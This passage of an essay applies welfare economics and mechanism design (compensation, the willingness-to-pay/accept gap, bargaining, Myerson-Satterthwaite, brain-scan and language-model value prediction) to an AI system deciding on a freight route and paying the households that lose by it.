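Coate offers a way to compare them, which he traces to Little's advice to weigh a policy change against the other feasible changes. He calls a change *efficient* if no other feasible change is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. An inefficient change is a mistake whatever one thinks about distribution. If a change is efficient, it is a sensible way to bring about its particular pattern of gains and losses, but Coate leaves the policymaker to judge whether that pattern is desirable.

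Whether a change is efficient depends on what else the government can do. Coate's first example is a cap on the price of a good. Suppose the cap is worth $3,500 to buyers but costs the firms' owners $4,500, because the firms produce less. If the government has no other tool, the cap may be efficient. If it can tax profits without affecting output, it can take $3,500 from the owners and give it to the buyers. The buyers do as well as under the cap and the owners keep $1,000 more, so the cap is now inefficient. Giving an AI system the power to make payments can therefore make an otherwise efficient policy inefficient.

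Coate's second example shows how much depends on the cost of moving money. A government decides whether to provide something that everyone can use, and it can also redistribute through a flat tax that funds an equal payment to each citizen. A share δ of the tax revenue disappears along the way. Coate shows that providing the good is efficient only if

v̄ − C/n ≥ δȳ(v_R − v_P)/(y_R − y_P).

Here v̄ is what the good is worth to the average citizen, C/n is its cost per head, and ȳ is average income. The richer and poorer groups value the good at v_R and v_P and have incomes y_R and y_P.

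Suppose half the households in a town earn $80,000 and half earn $20,000. The council is considering a playground and a marina, each of which would cost every household $100. The playground is worth $150 to a poorer household and $40 to a richer one, an average of $95. The marina is worth $50 to a poorer household and $160 to a richer one, an average of $105.

| | Each poorer household | Each richer household |
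|---|---|---|
| Playground | +$50 | −$60 |
| Higher tax instead, 12% of revenue lost | +$50 | −$75 |
| Higher tax instead, nothing lost | +$50 | −$50 |
| Marina | −$50 | +$60 |
| Lower tax instead, 12% of revenue lost | −$50 | +$75 |
| Lower tax instead, nothing lost | −$50 | +$50 |

When 12% of the revenue disappears, the playground is efficient even though it is worth less on average than it costs, because helping the poorer households by the same amount through taxes would cost the richer ones more. The marina is inefficient, because a tax cut would take the same $50 from each poorer household and give each richer one $75 instead of $60. If no revenue disappears, the playground is inefficient and the marina is efficient, because the condition is then that the average value must be at least the cost.

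Arnold Harberger objected in 1978 that giving extra weight to poor people's gains could favour projects that help the poor less efficiently than other programmes would. His objection becomes stronger as sending payments becomes cheaper, because a system that can send money at almost no cost has little reason to build a playground mainly to help poorer households.

Unpaid freight is still efficient when payments are cheap. In the freight district, freight with payments is better for all 100 households than a quiet street without payments, so doing nothing is inefficient. But the eighty households that gain from freight get $50 each without payments and only $15 with them. No other package is better for everyone than unpaid freight, so it is efficient, even though it leaves twenty households $120 worse off. Because both freight packages are efficient, a planner still needs something like Little's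 distributional part to choose between them.

Coate acknowledges that his approach needs a lot of information, since an analyst cannot examine every alternative policy. He suggests varying the details of the proposal and comparing it with redistribution through taxes or compensation. An AI system could search more widely, but it should count as options only the packages it could deliver. If it may issue the freight permit but has no authority to charge the eighty households, freight with payments is not yet one of its options. Coate is wary of taking such limits for granted, because showing politicians a better package may persuade them to allow it.

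### Full compensation and a bad distribution

Paying the losers in full does not guarantee a good distribution. De Jasay describes a dam that brings electricity to the region's towns but floods farmers' valley fields, leaving them only their hillside sheep runs. He reports the objection that such a change could make rich gainers much richer and leave poor losers about as poor as before, even if the compensation is real. Suppose each farming family earns $10,000 a year, loses $4,000 of it to the dam and is paid $4,000 a year in compensation. The dam's owners make $5 million a year after these payments. Nobody is worse off, so Radomysler's worry does not arise, but the gap between the owners and the farmers has grown much wider.

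The dam passes the bribery part because no losers are left to offer a bribe. Whether it fails the criterion as a whole depends on how one reads the criterion. In the sentence Coate quotes, a change is desirable *if* it meets both conditions, so other changes could be desirable for other reasons. On that reading, a planner can approve the dam as a Pareto improvement. Bliss and Joshi describe the two parts as a checklist that a change must satisfy to count as an improvement. On their reading, anyone who thinks the wider gap makes the redistribution bad has to reject a change that harms nobody.

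A planner who follows the checklist can make serious mistakes if he judges distribution only by who has what. *Beyond Pareto Optimality* (Ng, 1982) proves this with an example in which two people, Jan and Kelvin, share 10 units of petrol. Jan likes hot weather if she has 7 units, enough to drive to the beach. Kelvin likes cold weather if he has 7 units, enough to go skiing. When either doesn't have enough petrol for the trip, that person prefers the other kind of weather, even with less petrol.

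| Weather | Jan's petrol | Kelvin's petrol |
|---|---|---|
| Hot | 7 | 3 |
| Hot | 5 | 5 |
| Cold | 3 | 7 |
| Cold | 5 | 5 |

At first the weather is hot and Jan has 7 units of petrol. A planner who favours equal shares gives Jan and Kelvin 5 units each, so Jan cannot swim. Both would prefer cold weather with 7 units for Kelvin, and the planner agrees. He then equalises the petrol again, so Kelvin cannot ski. Jan and Kelvin are now both worse off than when they started, although every step either made the shares equal or pleased both of them.

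Ng concludes that distributional judgments must consider how much better or worse off each person is, which requires the comparisons Little defended. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* suggests a unit for these comparisons, the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice. An AI system that judged distribution only by incomes or payments could make the same mistake as the planner with the petrol.

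Measuring well-being does not settle whether to build the dam, because a planner could still dislike the gap between the farmers and the owners. But cancelling the dam for that reason would deprive the towns of electricity and leave the farmers no better off. Chipman and Moore's question suggests a better use for the distributional part. If the same dam could fund a payment of $6,000 to each family instead of $4,000, the planner can choose the larger payment and still build the dam. If no better division is feasible, he should build it with the smaller payment, unless the owners' new wealth would itself harm the farmers, for example by raising local land prices or giving the owners control of the district council. In that case $4,000 would not be full compensation, because it leaves out those harms.

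## From what starting point is a loss measured, and who keeps what is left over?

Nearly all the freight examples so far measured losses from a quiet street. A household that loses sleep is worse off than it was the night before, and the payment it receives has to make up the difference. A *starting point* is the situation and set of rights from which someone counts gains and losses, and a quiet street is only one possible starting point. The claim that a decision leaves nobody worse off has no content until somebody specifies which starting point to use.

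### The street today, the street without the system, or a right to quiet

Suppose the council voted last year to open the route in January without paying anyone, then handed the matter to an AI system in December. The system opens the route on the same date and pays each of the twenty households $30. Each needs $120 to put up with the noise, so each is $90 worse off than in December but $30 better off than under the council's plan. If the households have a legal right to a quiet street, the system has taken that right and paid them a quarter of what they would need to give it up.

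Measuring losses from the present situation protects whatever already exists, including a nuisance that began last week. Glick and Lozada (2021), in *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics*, argue that every economic definition of efficiency favours the wealthy, in some cases because it takes the existing distribution of assets as given. Measuring losses from what would have happened without the AI system requires a forecast, which the system itself may make. If it exaggerates how bad things would have been, it can harm people and still report that nobody lost.

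Measuring a loss against people's rights requires no forecast, but someone has to assign those rights. Krier calls this "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". He would start from the rights that courts have built up over centuries and leave any changes to democratic politics. Old law may offer little guidance on lorries at three in the morning, but the AI system would at least not be choosing the standard for its own decisions.

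### When the right settles the outcome

Many economists have thought that the assignment of rights mostly affects who pays. According to the Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, people who can bargain at no cost will put a resource to the same use whoever owns it at first, as long as the change in their wealth has little effect on what they want. The original freight figures fit this. If the twenty hold a right to quiet, the eighty can buy them out for anything between $2,400 and $4,000. If the hauliers hold a right of passage, the twenty cannot raise the $4,000 needed to stop them. The lorries run either way, and the right determines only whether the twenty get any money.

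Now suppose that each of the twenty would accept no less than $220 but could pay only $120 to stop the lorries.

| Who holds the right | Most the other side can offer | Least the holder would take | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents, to quiet | $4,000 | $4,400 | No freight |
| Hauliers, to passage | $2,400 | $4,000 | Freight |

A system that will not leave anyone worse off will keep the street quiet if it is quiet today and keep the lorries running if they run today, and even free bargaining cannot change either result. This makes uncompensated harm hard to undo. If the system opens the route without paying the residents and then treats freight as the new starting point, they have to pay $4,000 to get back the quiet they would not have sold for less than $4,400.

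The $220 is each resident's compensating variation. The $120 is the *equivalent variation*, the sum whose loss would hurt as much as the change. Hammond (1994), in *Money Metric Measures of Individual and Social Welfare Allowing for Environmental Externalities*, treats both as versions of one measure. The compensating variation uses the situation after the change as its reference, and the equivalent variation uses the situation before it. If the street starts out quiet, freight fails Kaldor's test, which counts each loss at $220, but passes Hicks's, which counts it at $120.

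Hammitt (2015), in *Implications of the WTP–WTA Disparity for Benefit–Cost Analysis*, argues that a wide gap between willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA) only makes this old conflict more common. When some people gain and others lose, he would rather ask directly whether the gains justify the harms than argue about which measure to use. That is sound advice for an analyst writing a report, but a system that makes payments still has to set the amount.

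### How wide the gap is

The best-known evidence comes from *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990), in which 44 Cornell students first traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for set amounts of cash. The students made 33 trades over three rounds, exactly as many as theory predicted. The experimenters then gave half the students a coffee mug that sold for $6 in the campus bookstore. If owning a mug did not change what it was worth to someone, about 11 mugs should have changed hands in each round, but the students traded only 4, 1, 2 and 2 over four rounds. The median owner wanted $5.25 for a mug, while the median buyer would pay between $2.25 and $2.75.

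Confusion about the rules cannot explain the result, since the same students had traded tokens without trouble. Hard bargaining cannot explain it either, because in another experiment Kahneman and colleagues drew the price at random, so nobody could gain by misstating a value, and the medians were still $5.75 for sellers and $2.25 for buyers. They also tested a group of "choosers", who had no mug and picked either a mug or cash at each price. Choosers faced the same options as sellers, yet their median value was $3.12, against $7.12 for sellers and $2.87 for buyers. Most of the gap therefore came from sellers' reluctance to give up a mug they had received only minutes earlier.

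In the experiment closest to the freight case, 35 pairs of students played a simple game, and the winner in each pair received a chocolate bar. The two could then bargain over it for as long as they liked. About half the bars should have changed hands, but only seven did.

Tuncel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, pooled studies of many kinds of goods and found that, on average, people asked 3.28 times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. For environmental goods, they asked 6.23 times as much. The gap was smaller for ordinary private goods, for people with experience of valuing the good, and in studies that gave people no reason to misstate their values. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler reported in 2005 that the gap disappeared under careful experimental procedures. However, Fehr and colleagues repeated the work in 2015 and still found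 a gap for mugs, according to FORRT's replication atlas entry, *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect," Subject Misconceptions*.

### When nothing can replace what is lost

People may ask more to give up something than they would pay to get it, even when they have no special attachment to what they own. Hanemann (1991), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, attributed this gap to a lack of substitutes. Someone who can replace a lost good cheaply needs only the price of the replacement as compensation. If nothing can replace it, the asking price can rise without limit, but the most a person can pay is limited by their means.

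Suppose a household has $264 to spare and 11 quiet hours a night, which freight lorries would cut to 6. Its well-being depends on its spare money multiplied by its quiet hours, just as Eve's depended on loaves multiplied by bottles. If the lorries run and it receives $220 in compensation, it has $484 and 6 quiet hours, which is as good as its original position because 484 × 6 = 264 × 11. If it instead pays $120 to stop the lorries, it has $144 and 11 quiet hours, which is as good as having the lorries without compensation because 144 × 11 = 264 × 6. The household therefore needs $220 to accept the lorries but would pay at most $120 to stop them, even though it makes no mistake and has no particular dislike of losses.

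Suppose that soundproof windows costing $130 would restore all 11 hours. The household would accept $130, because it could buy the windows and be back where it started. The twenty households would need $2,600 instead of $4,400, and freight could go ahead even if they held a right to quiet. A system that can supply a good substitute may therefore settle a dispute that cash alone would not settle.

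*Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Shogren et al., 1994) tested this explanation experimentally. The two values converged for candy bars and mugs, which people can easily replace. For a reduced health risk, which has no close substitute, the gap persisted even after repeated rounds and full information. The convergence for mugs conflicts with the results of Kahneman and colleagues, so the availability of substitutes probably doesn't fully explain the gap. But broken sleep is more like a health risk than a mug, so the gap may persist there too.

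### Correct the gap or respect it?

Krier notes that agents could correct for people's reluctance to give things up, but leaves open whether they should "debias" a negotiation or represent their users faithfully. The choice can determine whether the lorries run. In the simplest model of loss aversion, an owner multiplies a good's underlying value by some factor and a buyer divides it by the same factor. A resident who asks $220 and would pay $120 then has an underlying value of about $162. For twenty residents, the total is roughly $3,250, so a system that corrected their figures would open the route and pay each of them $58 less than the minimum they would accept.

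This correction is questionable for two reasons. First, the household with $264 to spare gives the same two answers without any loss aversion, so the system cannot tell from the answers alone whether there is a bias to remove. Second, in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) found little sign that loss aversion causes the gap. They surveyed 4,000 American adults, who set buying and selling prices for lottery tickets and chose among gambles that revealed how much they disliked losses. The gap was present in every subgroup, but people who disliked losses more did not have larger gaps. A person's selling price also gave almost no information about their buying price, which makes it harder to recover a single true value from the pair. Other researchers have found a link between the gap and loss aversion, among students and in a German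 sample, so the question is still open.

One of the theories that Chapman and colleagues think fits their data is that people are unsure what a thing is worth to them, so they refuse to sell for less than their highest estimate or buy for more than their lowest. If so, a system could do better by narrowing the gap between those estimates with a month of trial freight that the residents can end whenever they like. If a resident still wants $220 after the trial, a payment of $162 does not fully compensate her. Because the residents hold the right, the eighty may then have to do without freight.

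### Why a poor household may accept little

A household with the same preferences but only $132 to spare would accept $110 for the same five hours of noise. It loses as much sleep as its richer neighbour, but each dollar is worth more to it. Twenty such households would accept $2,200 in total, while a richer street would require $4,400. A system looking for a route where it can fully compensate the residents will send the lorries past the poorer homes, and everyone there will agree to it.

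Krier gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs cash now. Hammond objects to counting every dollar equally and proposes measuring a change by the payment that, if made equally to everyone, would have the same effect on social welfare. This measure requires a judgment about how much each person's well-being counts.

If we tried to protect the poorer street by insisting on the richer street's price of $220, the eighty would refuse to pay, and the poorer residents would lose an offer they wanted. It would be better to pay them more than $110 but less than the $200 each that the eighty could afford. Krier suggests that residents' agents could form a coalition and name a collective price, which might achieve this. But the residents' bargaining position is still weak, because the other side may know that they would settle for $110.

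### Paying before or after the harm

Some losses are uncertain when the system decides. Suppose the lorries have a 1% chance of cracking the walls of each of the twenty houses, and a repair costs $5,000. The average loss is $50 per house. If the system pays every household $60 in advance, each may reasonably accept, and at that moment all twenty are better off in their own judgment. But there is an 18% chance that at least one wall cracks, and a household with a cracked wall is then $4,940 worse off than if the route had stayed closed.

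If the system waits and pays $5,000 to any household whose wall cracks, nobody ends up worse off. The average cost is also lower, at $1,000 instead of $1,200, although the system has to keep a reserve for a bad year. Paying afterwards is better for this kind of harm, as long as someone can tell which cracks the lorries caused.

Whether paying in advance is fair also depends on what people know. If the system has seen a survey showing that number 14 has weak foundations, $60 is a bad offer for that household, even if the household happily accepts it. The gamble is fair only if the system shares its forecasts, and once it does, the household will ask for much more.

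A payment after the event cannot compensate someone who has died, so payment for a deadly risk has to be made beforehand. The size of that payment depends heavily on the starting point. Kahneman and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Thaler that people demanded ten to a hundred times as much to accept a 0.001 risk of sudden death as they would pay to remove an existing risk of the same size. The method fails altogether for large risks because, as Hammond points out, a person might give up everything they own to avoid one.

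### Dividing the surplus

Paying each loser exactly what they need leaves them neither better nor worse off. In the original freight district, where each of the twenty losers needs $120, the whole $1,600 surplus then goes to the eighty households that wanted the lorries.

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for dividing the gains from a deal. The parties measure what each would gain over having no deal, then choose the deal that makes the product of those gains largest. Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher, has developed a related "geometric" approach that also combines people's interests by multiplying instead of adding.

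*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* shows why it matters to such rules whether people can pay each other. Alice and Bob have to divide 100 tokens. Alice can exchange each token for a cent, and Bob can exchange each for $10 million. If they can only divide tokens, the Nash solution gives them 50 each, because 50 × 50 is the largest product. Alice gets 50 cents, and nobody collects half of the possible billion dollars. If Bob can pay Alice, he takes all the tokens and gives her $500 million. When each dollar is worth the same to both of them and both have enough to pay, the Nash solution is to make the total as large as possible and split it equally.

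Readers of the post disagreed about whether this is fair. One objected that it ignores Bob's far better exchange rate, and another thought a purely rational Alice should expect no more than a dollar, the most she could get from the tokens alone. The post's author replied that the billion exists only if both agree, though Bob should first recover anything he had spent to get his better rate.

In the freight district, "equally" depends on who the parties are. The figures below leave out running costs.

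| Division | Each of the 20 receives | Each of the 20 gains | Each of the 80 gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare compensation | $120 | $0 | $20 |
| Nash solution, 100 separate households | $136 | $16 | $16 |
| Nash solution, two groups | $160 | $40 | $10 |

Bargaining as one group against another raises each resident's gain from $16 to $40. The Nash solution gives less to people who need money urgently. If the value of the residents' share rises only with its square root, so that the first dollars matter most, the two-group solution gives them $533 of the surplus in total instead of $800. A designer who wants to protect poorer residents should write the division into the rules instead of leaving it to this kind of bargaining.

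When people bargain face to face, they often come close to an equal split. Before the chocolate bars, Kahneman and colleagues had the same pairs bargain over a ticket worth $3 to one student and $5 to the other. Of the 35 pairs, 29 reached a deal, at an average price of $4.09, 12 of them at exactly $4.

### Paying people to stop

Under any of these rules, a person can get a better deal by making the other side worse off if no deal is reached. Suppose a haulier with a right of passage threatens to drive an empty lorry past the houses every night. Doing so would cost him $100, and the residents would pay up to $2,400 to stop it. If the starting point is that the lorry runs, calling it off saves the two sides $2,500 in total, and an equal split gives each a gain of $1,250. The residents therefore pay him $1,150 to drop a plan he had no other reason to make. Both sides are better off than if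 he had carried out the threat, so the payment counts as a Pareto improvement.

The system can remove this incentive by measuring losses from what each side would do if no payment were available. Without the prospect of $1,150, the haulier would leave the empty lorry in the depot, so the residents owe him nothing. It is hard to tell him apart from a haulier who really has night deliveries to make, because a clever extortionist will carry some cargo to make his trips look genuine.

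People can also incur losses deliberately to claim compensation. Someone might rent a flat beside the planned route just to be paid for the noise. Unlike someone who exaggerates a loss, this person would really be harmed. Paying only people who lived there before the plan became public would prevent this, but it would also exclude anyone who moved in later for ordinary reasons.

Krier worries about residents who hold out for an absurd price, and he suggests two deterrents. Residents could pay a regular fee in proportion to the price they claim, or a group that vetoes a project could have to reimburse everyone who loses by the veto. Both would discourage extortion, but they would also penalise a resident who honestly needs $220. Under the reimbursement rule, if the twenty refuse to allow freight, they owe the eighty $4,000. That is $200 for each of the twenty households, and each can pay at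 most $120. Because they could not afford to refuse, the lorries would run as if the hauliers held the right of passage, even though the residents formally have a right to quiet.

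## Can the system find out how much each loser needs?

So far, the AI system has mostly known what each household beside the freight route would need. Suppose ten of the twenty are heavy sleepers who would lose $20 each, and ten are light sleepers who would lose $220 each. The losses still total $2,400, and the eighty households that want the freight still gain $4,000. But if the system pays everyone the average loss of $120, each heavy sleeper gains $100 and each light sleeper ends up $100 worse off. If it can't tell the two groups apart, it has to offer all twenty households $220 to leave no one worse off. That costs $4,400, which is $400 more than the freight is worth to the eighty.

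### Why asking does not work

If the system pays people whatever they claim, they have a reason to exaggerate, and inflated claims can close a worthwhile route. If one heavy sleeper reports $220 instead of $20 and her neighbours are honest, the total rises only from $2,400 to $2,600, so the freight still runs and she makes an extra $200. But if nine of the ten heavy sleepers do the same, the claims reach $4,200 and the freight doesn't run.

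Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, point out that gainers have the opposite incentive, to understate their gains so that they pay less. The only reason for either side to be honest is that a lie might block a change they want. This reason weakens as the group grows, because one person's report rarely decides the outcome in a large group.

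### Paying people so that honesty is their best choice

A procedure is *incentive compatible* if nobody gains by misreporting what they want. The best-known example is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) lists among the classical tools of mechanism design. Mechanism design is the branch of game theory that looks for rules under which self-interested people with private information will produce the result a designer wants.

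Suppose three neighbours share a lane and the system must decide whether to open it to lorries. A baker would gain $90, a grocer would gain $60 and a nurse who sleeps during the day would lose $100. The system asks for these figures and opens the lane if the reported gains at least equal the reported losses. It then charges each gainer the smallest gain, and pays each loser the largest loss, that they could have reported without changing the decision.

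| | Gain or loss from lorries | Payment | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | +$90 | pays $40 | +$50 |
| Grocer | +$60 | pays $10 | +$50 |
| Nurse | −$100 | receives $150 | +$50 |

The nurse's payment is $150 because the other two gain $150 between them. She cannot raise it by exaggerating her loss. If she claims $140, the lane still opens and she still gets $150. If she claims $160, the lane stays closed and she misses a gain of $50. She cannot benefit from understating her loss either. If she would really lose $170 but claimed $120, the lane would open and she would get only $150. Her report affects only whether the lane opens, and an honest report opens it exactly when $150 is enough for her. The same reasoning applies to the baker and the grocer, whatever the others report.

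The drawback is that the system collects $50 and pays out $150, so it needs $100 from outside. Lorries are worth only $50 to the three neighbours together, but the payments give each of them the full $50.

The system can save money by adding charges that depend only on what the *other* people report, since nobody can lower their own charge by lying. The usual version of the mechanism does this, and it would charge the nurse $150. The system would then make $50 instead of losing $100, but the nurse would have to live with the noise and get no compensation.

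In the freight district, the generous version would cost $34,400. The freight has a surplus of $1,600, so the system would pay each heavy sleeper $1,620 and each light sleeper $1,820, the most each could have claimed with the route still opening. None of the eighty would pay anything, because the freight would still go ahead if any single one of them reported no gain. If the system knows that no loss exceeds $220 and that each of the eighty gains $50, it can cap the payments and collect the full $4,000. It then pays out $4,400, which leaves the original shortfall of $400.

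### The limit for one buyer and one seller

William Vickrey showed that no procedure can make honesty best whatever other people do, manage without outside money and always reach an efficient result. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet avoided the shortfall by requiring only that honesty be each person's best choice on average, when everyone else is honest. Their procedure balances the budget, but some people can expect to lose by taking part. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) shows that this problem can arise even with one buyer and one seller. If neither knows how much the other values the item, and a trade might not be worthwhile, no procedure can guarantee an efficient result without outside money or the possibility that one of them expects to lose.

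Myerson and Satterthwaite added the requirement that taking part be voluntary. In their model, one seller and one buyer each know their own value for an object but not the other's. The two values are independent, each can fall anywhere within a range, and the ranges overlap. Both people care only about their average gain, and a dollar is always worth the same to them. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

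- A deal happens whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller, and never when the seller values it more.
- Honesty is each person's best choice when the other is honest.
- Neither person, knowing their own value, expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the deal has to put in money.

In the freight case, the seller could be one resident with a right to quiet, and the buyer a haulier who wants to drive past her house. Suppose the value each places on getting their way is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $240. The best procedure that needs no outside money produces a deal only if driving past is worth at least $60 more to the haulier than quiet is worth to the resident.

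A simple game achieves this. The resident and the haulier each name a price at the same time, and if his is higher, they trade at the midpoint. The haulier offers two thirds of his value plus $20, and the resident's best response is to ask for two thirds of her value plus $60. If quiet is worth $90 to her and passage is worth $180 to him, she asks for $120, he offers $140 and they settle on $130. If passage is worth only $120 to him, he offers $100 and the deal fails, although it would have produced a gain of $30.

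To work out how much this costs, it helps to rescale both values to run from 0 to 1. The amount *x* by which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's then has density 1 − *x*, so the average gain from making every worthwhile deal is

∫₀¹ x(1 − x) dx = 1/6.

If deals happen only when *x* is at least 1/4, the average gain is

∫_{1/4}^{1} x(1 − x) dx = 9/64.

*Optimal information structures in bilateral trade* (Schottmüller, 2023) gives the ratio as 84.375%, so the resident and the haulier gain $33.75 on average instead of $40.

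The textbook section *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* explains the shortfall with the same reasoning that applied to the nurse's payment. To make the buyer honest, a procedure has to give him the entire gain from the deal, and it has to do the same for the seller, so it needs twice the gain the deal produces. An outsider could cover the shortfall, but in this example the subsidy would average $40 per negotiation, as much as the average gain.

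The lost deals also favour whoever holds the right at the start. In *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, McKelvey and Page (2000) applied a generalised version of the theorem to the Coase theorem and found that, when gains and losses are spread evenly over a range, the most efficient procedure is always biased towards the status quo. Whether a street starts out quiet or with lorries, it will therefore stay that way too often.

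*Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with two parties, the best procedure without outside money always captures at least half of the possible gains, and in some cases no more than half.

### Why faster bargaining does not remove the limit

Myerson and Satterthwaite's result covers every possible set of bargaining rules. In any negotiation where both sides follow their best strategies, a coordinator could instead ask each side for its true value in confidence, carry out its strategy for it and announce the same result. If a side could gain by lying to the coordinator, its original strategy could not have been its best one. So it is enough to check procedures that simply ask people for their values, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that all of these fail.

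This argument, known as the *revelation principle*, applies equally to two neighbours bargaining and to two AI agents exchanging a million offers a second. The agents save time, but the resident's agent still has information that the haulier's agent lacks, and it can still get her a better price by withholding it.

### When everyone has a veto

The problem can get much worse with more people. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied a yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's consent. Each person privately knows what a yes is worth to them, and these values are independent. Under mild conditions, the chance that the group agrees to an efficient yes falls towards zero as the number of people grows. This can happen even when everyone knows that yes is the efficient answer.

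Suppose each resident is equally likely to be a heavy or a light sleeper, independently of the neighbours, and that freight brings in $200 per resident on the route. The average loss is $120, so freight is almost certain to be worthwhile. But a light sleeper will veto the route if paid less than $220, and a heavy sleeper can pretend to be a light one. The system can discourage this only by keeping the route closed when too many people make high claims, which makes such claims risky. With twenty residents, the best it can do is open the route if up to ten claim $220, usually open it if eleven do, and keep it closed if twelve or more do.

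| Residents on the route | Chance that freight is worthwhile | Best achievable chance that it opens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | over 99.9% | 73% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 38% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | 6% |

As the street gets longer, each claim matters less, so the system has to close the route more often to keep people honest.

The textbook section notes that in ordinary markets, by contrast, the losses per person shrink towards zero as buyers and sellers become more numerous, because a seller who asks too much loses the sale to someone else. A resident with a veto has no such competitor. If the lorries could use any of several streets, residents of different streets would compete and the system would have a better chance, but a route that needs every household's consent is more like a railway that needs every plot of land along the line. According to the article *Myerson & Satterthwaite (1983)*, Scott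 Kominers and Glen Weyl extended the impossibility result to this kind of purchase in 2012.

### Which condition to give up

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* suggests asking which property to relax and what the consequences would be. A government could provide the missing money, which is only $400 for the original freight district. It could remove the veto and accept that some losers will get too little. Or it could accept that some good projects will not go ahead.

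The system could also look for cases where the theorems' assumptions do not hold. Suppose it knows that *exactly* ten of the twenty residents are light sleepers. It can then offer $220 to anyone who claims to be a light sleeper and $30 to everyone else, and cancel the freight if more than ten people claim $220. If the others are honest, a heavy sleeper who lies closes the route and loses her $10 profit. The total cost is $2,500, which the gains easily cover. But if there are actually eleven light sleepers, honest reports will cancel the freight. And a heavy sleeper who expects a neighbour to lie has no reason to be honest, because the route will close anyway.

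More generally, if people's values are related, a procedure can check each report against the others. Lehrer and Neeman doubt that this helps much in large groups, because the designer would have to know what each person believes about each other person. A survey can measure how a population feels on average, but it can't easily uncover these individual beliefs. They proved that if the procedure treats everyone alike, and people's values are related only to those of others near them, the result in a very large group no longer depends on what anyone wants. Either almost nothing changes or the procedure overrides some people's vetoes.

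The assumption that a dollar is always worth the same also matters. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that two parties can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough or if their wealth affects their choices enough. Schottmüller found another exception, when people know less about their own values. In the $240 example, suppose the haulier learns only whether passage is worth more than $80 to him, and the resident learns only whether quiet is worth less than $160 to her. A fixed price of $120 then captures 88.9% of the possible gains, and finer categories raise this to 97.5%. An AI agent could give a haulier a deliberately vague forecast of his profits, but it cannot limit what a resident knows about her own sleep.

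### Measuring values with a brain scanner

All these limits assume that the system learns people's values only from what they report or how they bargain. *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value* (Krajbich and colleagues, 2009) tested a method that also uses brain scans. Ten people lay in a brain scanner and made 50 decisions about an imaginary good that everyone in a group would share. In each round, the experimenters told the participant how much the good was worth to that participant, either $0 to $2 or $8 to $10. The participant then reported a high or low value, and the group got the good if the reported values exceeded its cost. A computer program predicted from the scan whether the real value was high or low, and participants paid more tax if their report did not match the prediction.

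The program was right only 56% of the time, but people almost always told the truth. Participants with low values lied in 3.5% of cases and those with high values in 0.5%. The groups obtained 93% of the surplus that a fully informed planner could have achieved, compared with 23% for the best procedure without scans. In his thesis, Krajbich proved more generally that any informative signal of people's values can overcome the classic impossibility results.

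Such a weak signal can work because the system can base a bet on it. Suppose the system can guess with 60% accuracy whether a resident is a light sleeper. It pays $220 to anyone who claims to be one, but also requires them to take a bet that pays them $400 if the guess matches the claim and loses them $600 if it does not. An honest light sleeper breaks even on the bet on average, since 0.6 × $400 = 0.4 × $600. A heavy sleeper who lies loses an average of $200 on it, which cancels the extra $200 she hoped to make.

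This solves the budget problem on average, but not for each person. Four in ten honest light sleepers lose the bet and end up $600 worse off than on a quiet street. Greater accuracy lowers the stakes. If the guess is right 90% of the time, an honest light sleeper either wins $25 or loses $225. Krajbich and colleagues acknowledge that people who dislike risk or losses may not want to take part. In their own design, both types of participant could expect to gain at accuracy rates above 60%, which the scanner did not reach.

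The participants' values were also ones that the experimenters had just shown them on a screen. Real opinions about shared goods may be harder to detect. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* (Khaw, Grab and colleagues, 2015) found that the values people stated for environmental proposals did not correlate with activity in the valuation areas of their brains.

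According to Caltech, Antonio Rangel, a member of the 2009 Caltech team, imagined scanning a random sample of people to decide whether a new highway was worth the money. A sample might be enough to decide whether to build, but it would not show how much to pay the people who weren't scanned.

### Predicting people with language models

A language model can make guesses more cheaply than a brain scanner. Researchers build "digital twins" by giving a model a lot of information about one person and asking it to answer new questions as that person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test so far, with 19 studies and 164 outcomes. Each twin had its human's answers to more than 500 earlier questions.

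Peng and colleagues scored accuracy from 0 to 1, based on how far the twin's answer was from the person's on the available scale. The last column below shows the equivalent average error for a loss that could be anything from $0 to $240.

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Equivalent average error |
|---|---|---|
| Twin with the person's 500 answers | 0.748 | $60 |
| Model with the person's demographics only | 0.746 | $61 |
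| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | $64 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | $89 |

Hundreds of personal answers therefore improved accuracy very little. They helped the model rank people, but the average correlation between twins and humans was only 0.20. The twins' answers also varied less than the humans' answers for 154 of the 164 outcomes.

This is a serious weakness for a system that pays compensation, because paying predictions that stay close to the average has the same problem as paying everyone $120. With equal numbers of heavy and light sleepers, a correlation of 0.20 corresponds to guessing correctly 60% of the time. The best estimate of a household's loss is then $140 if the system guesses a light sleeper and $100 if it guesses a heavy one. If the system pays these estimates, it underpays every light sleeper by at least $80.

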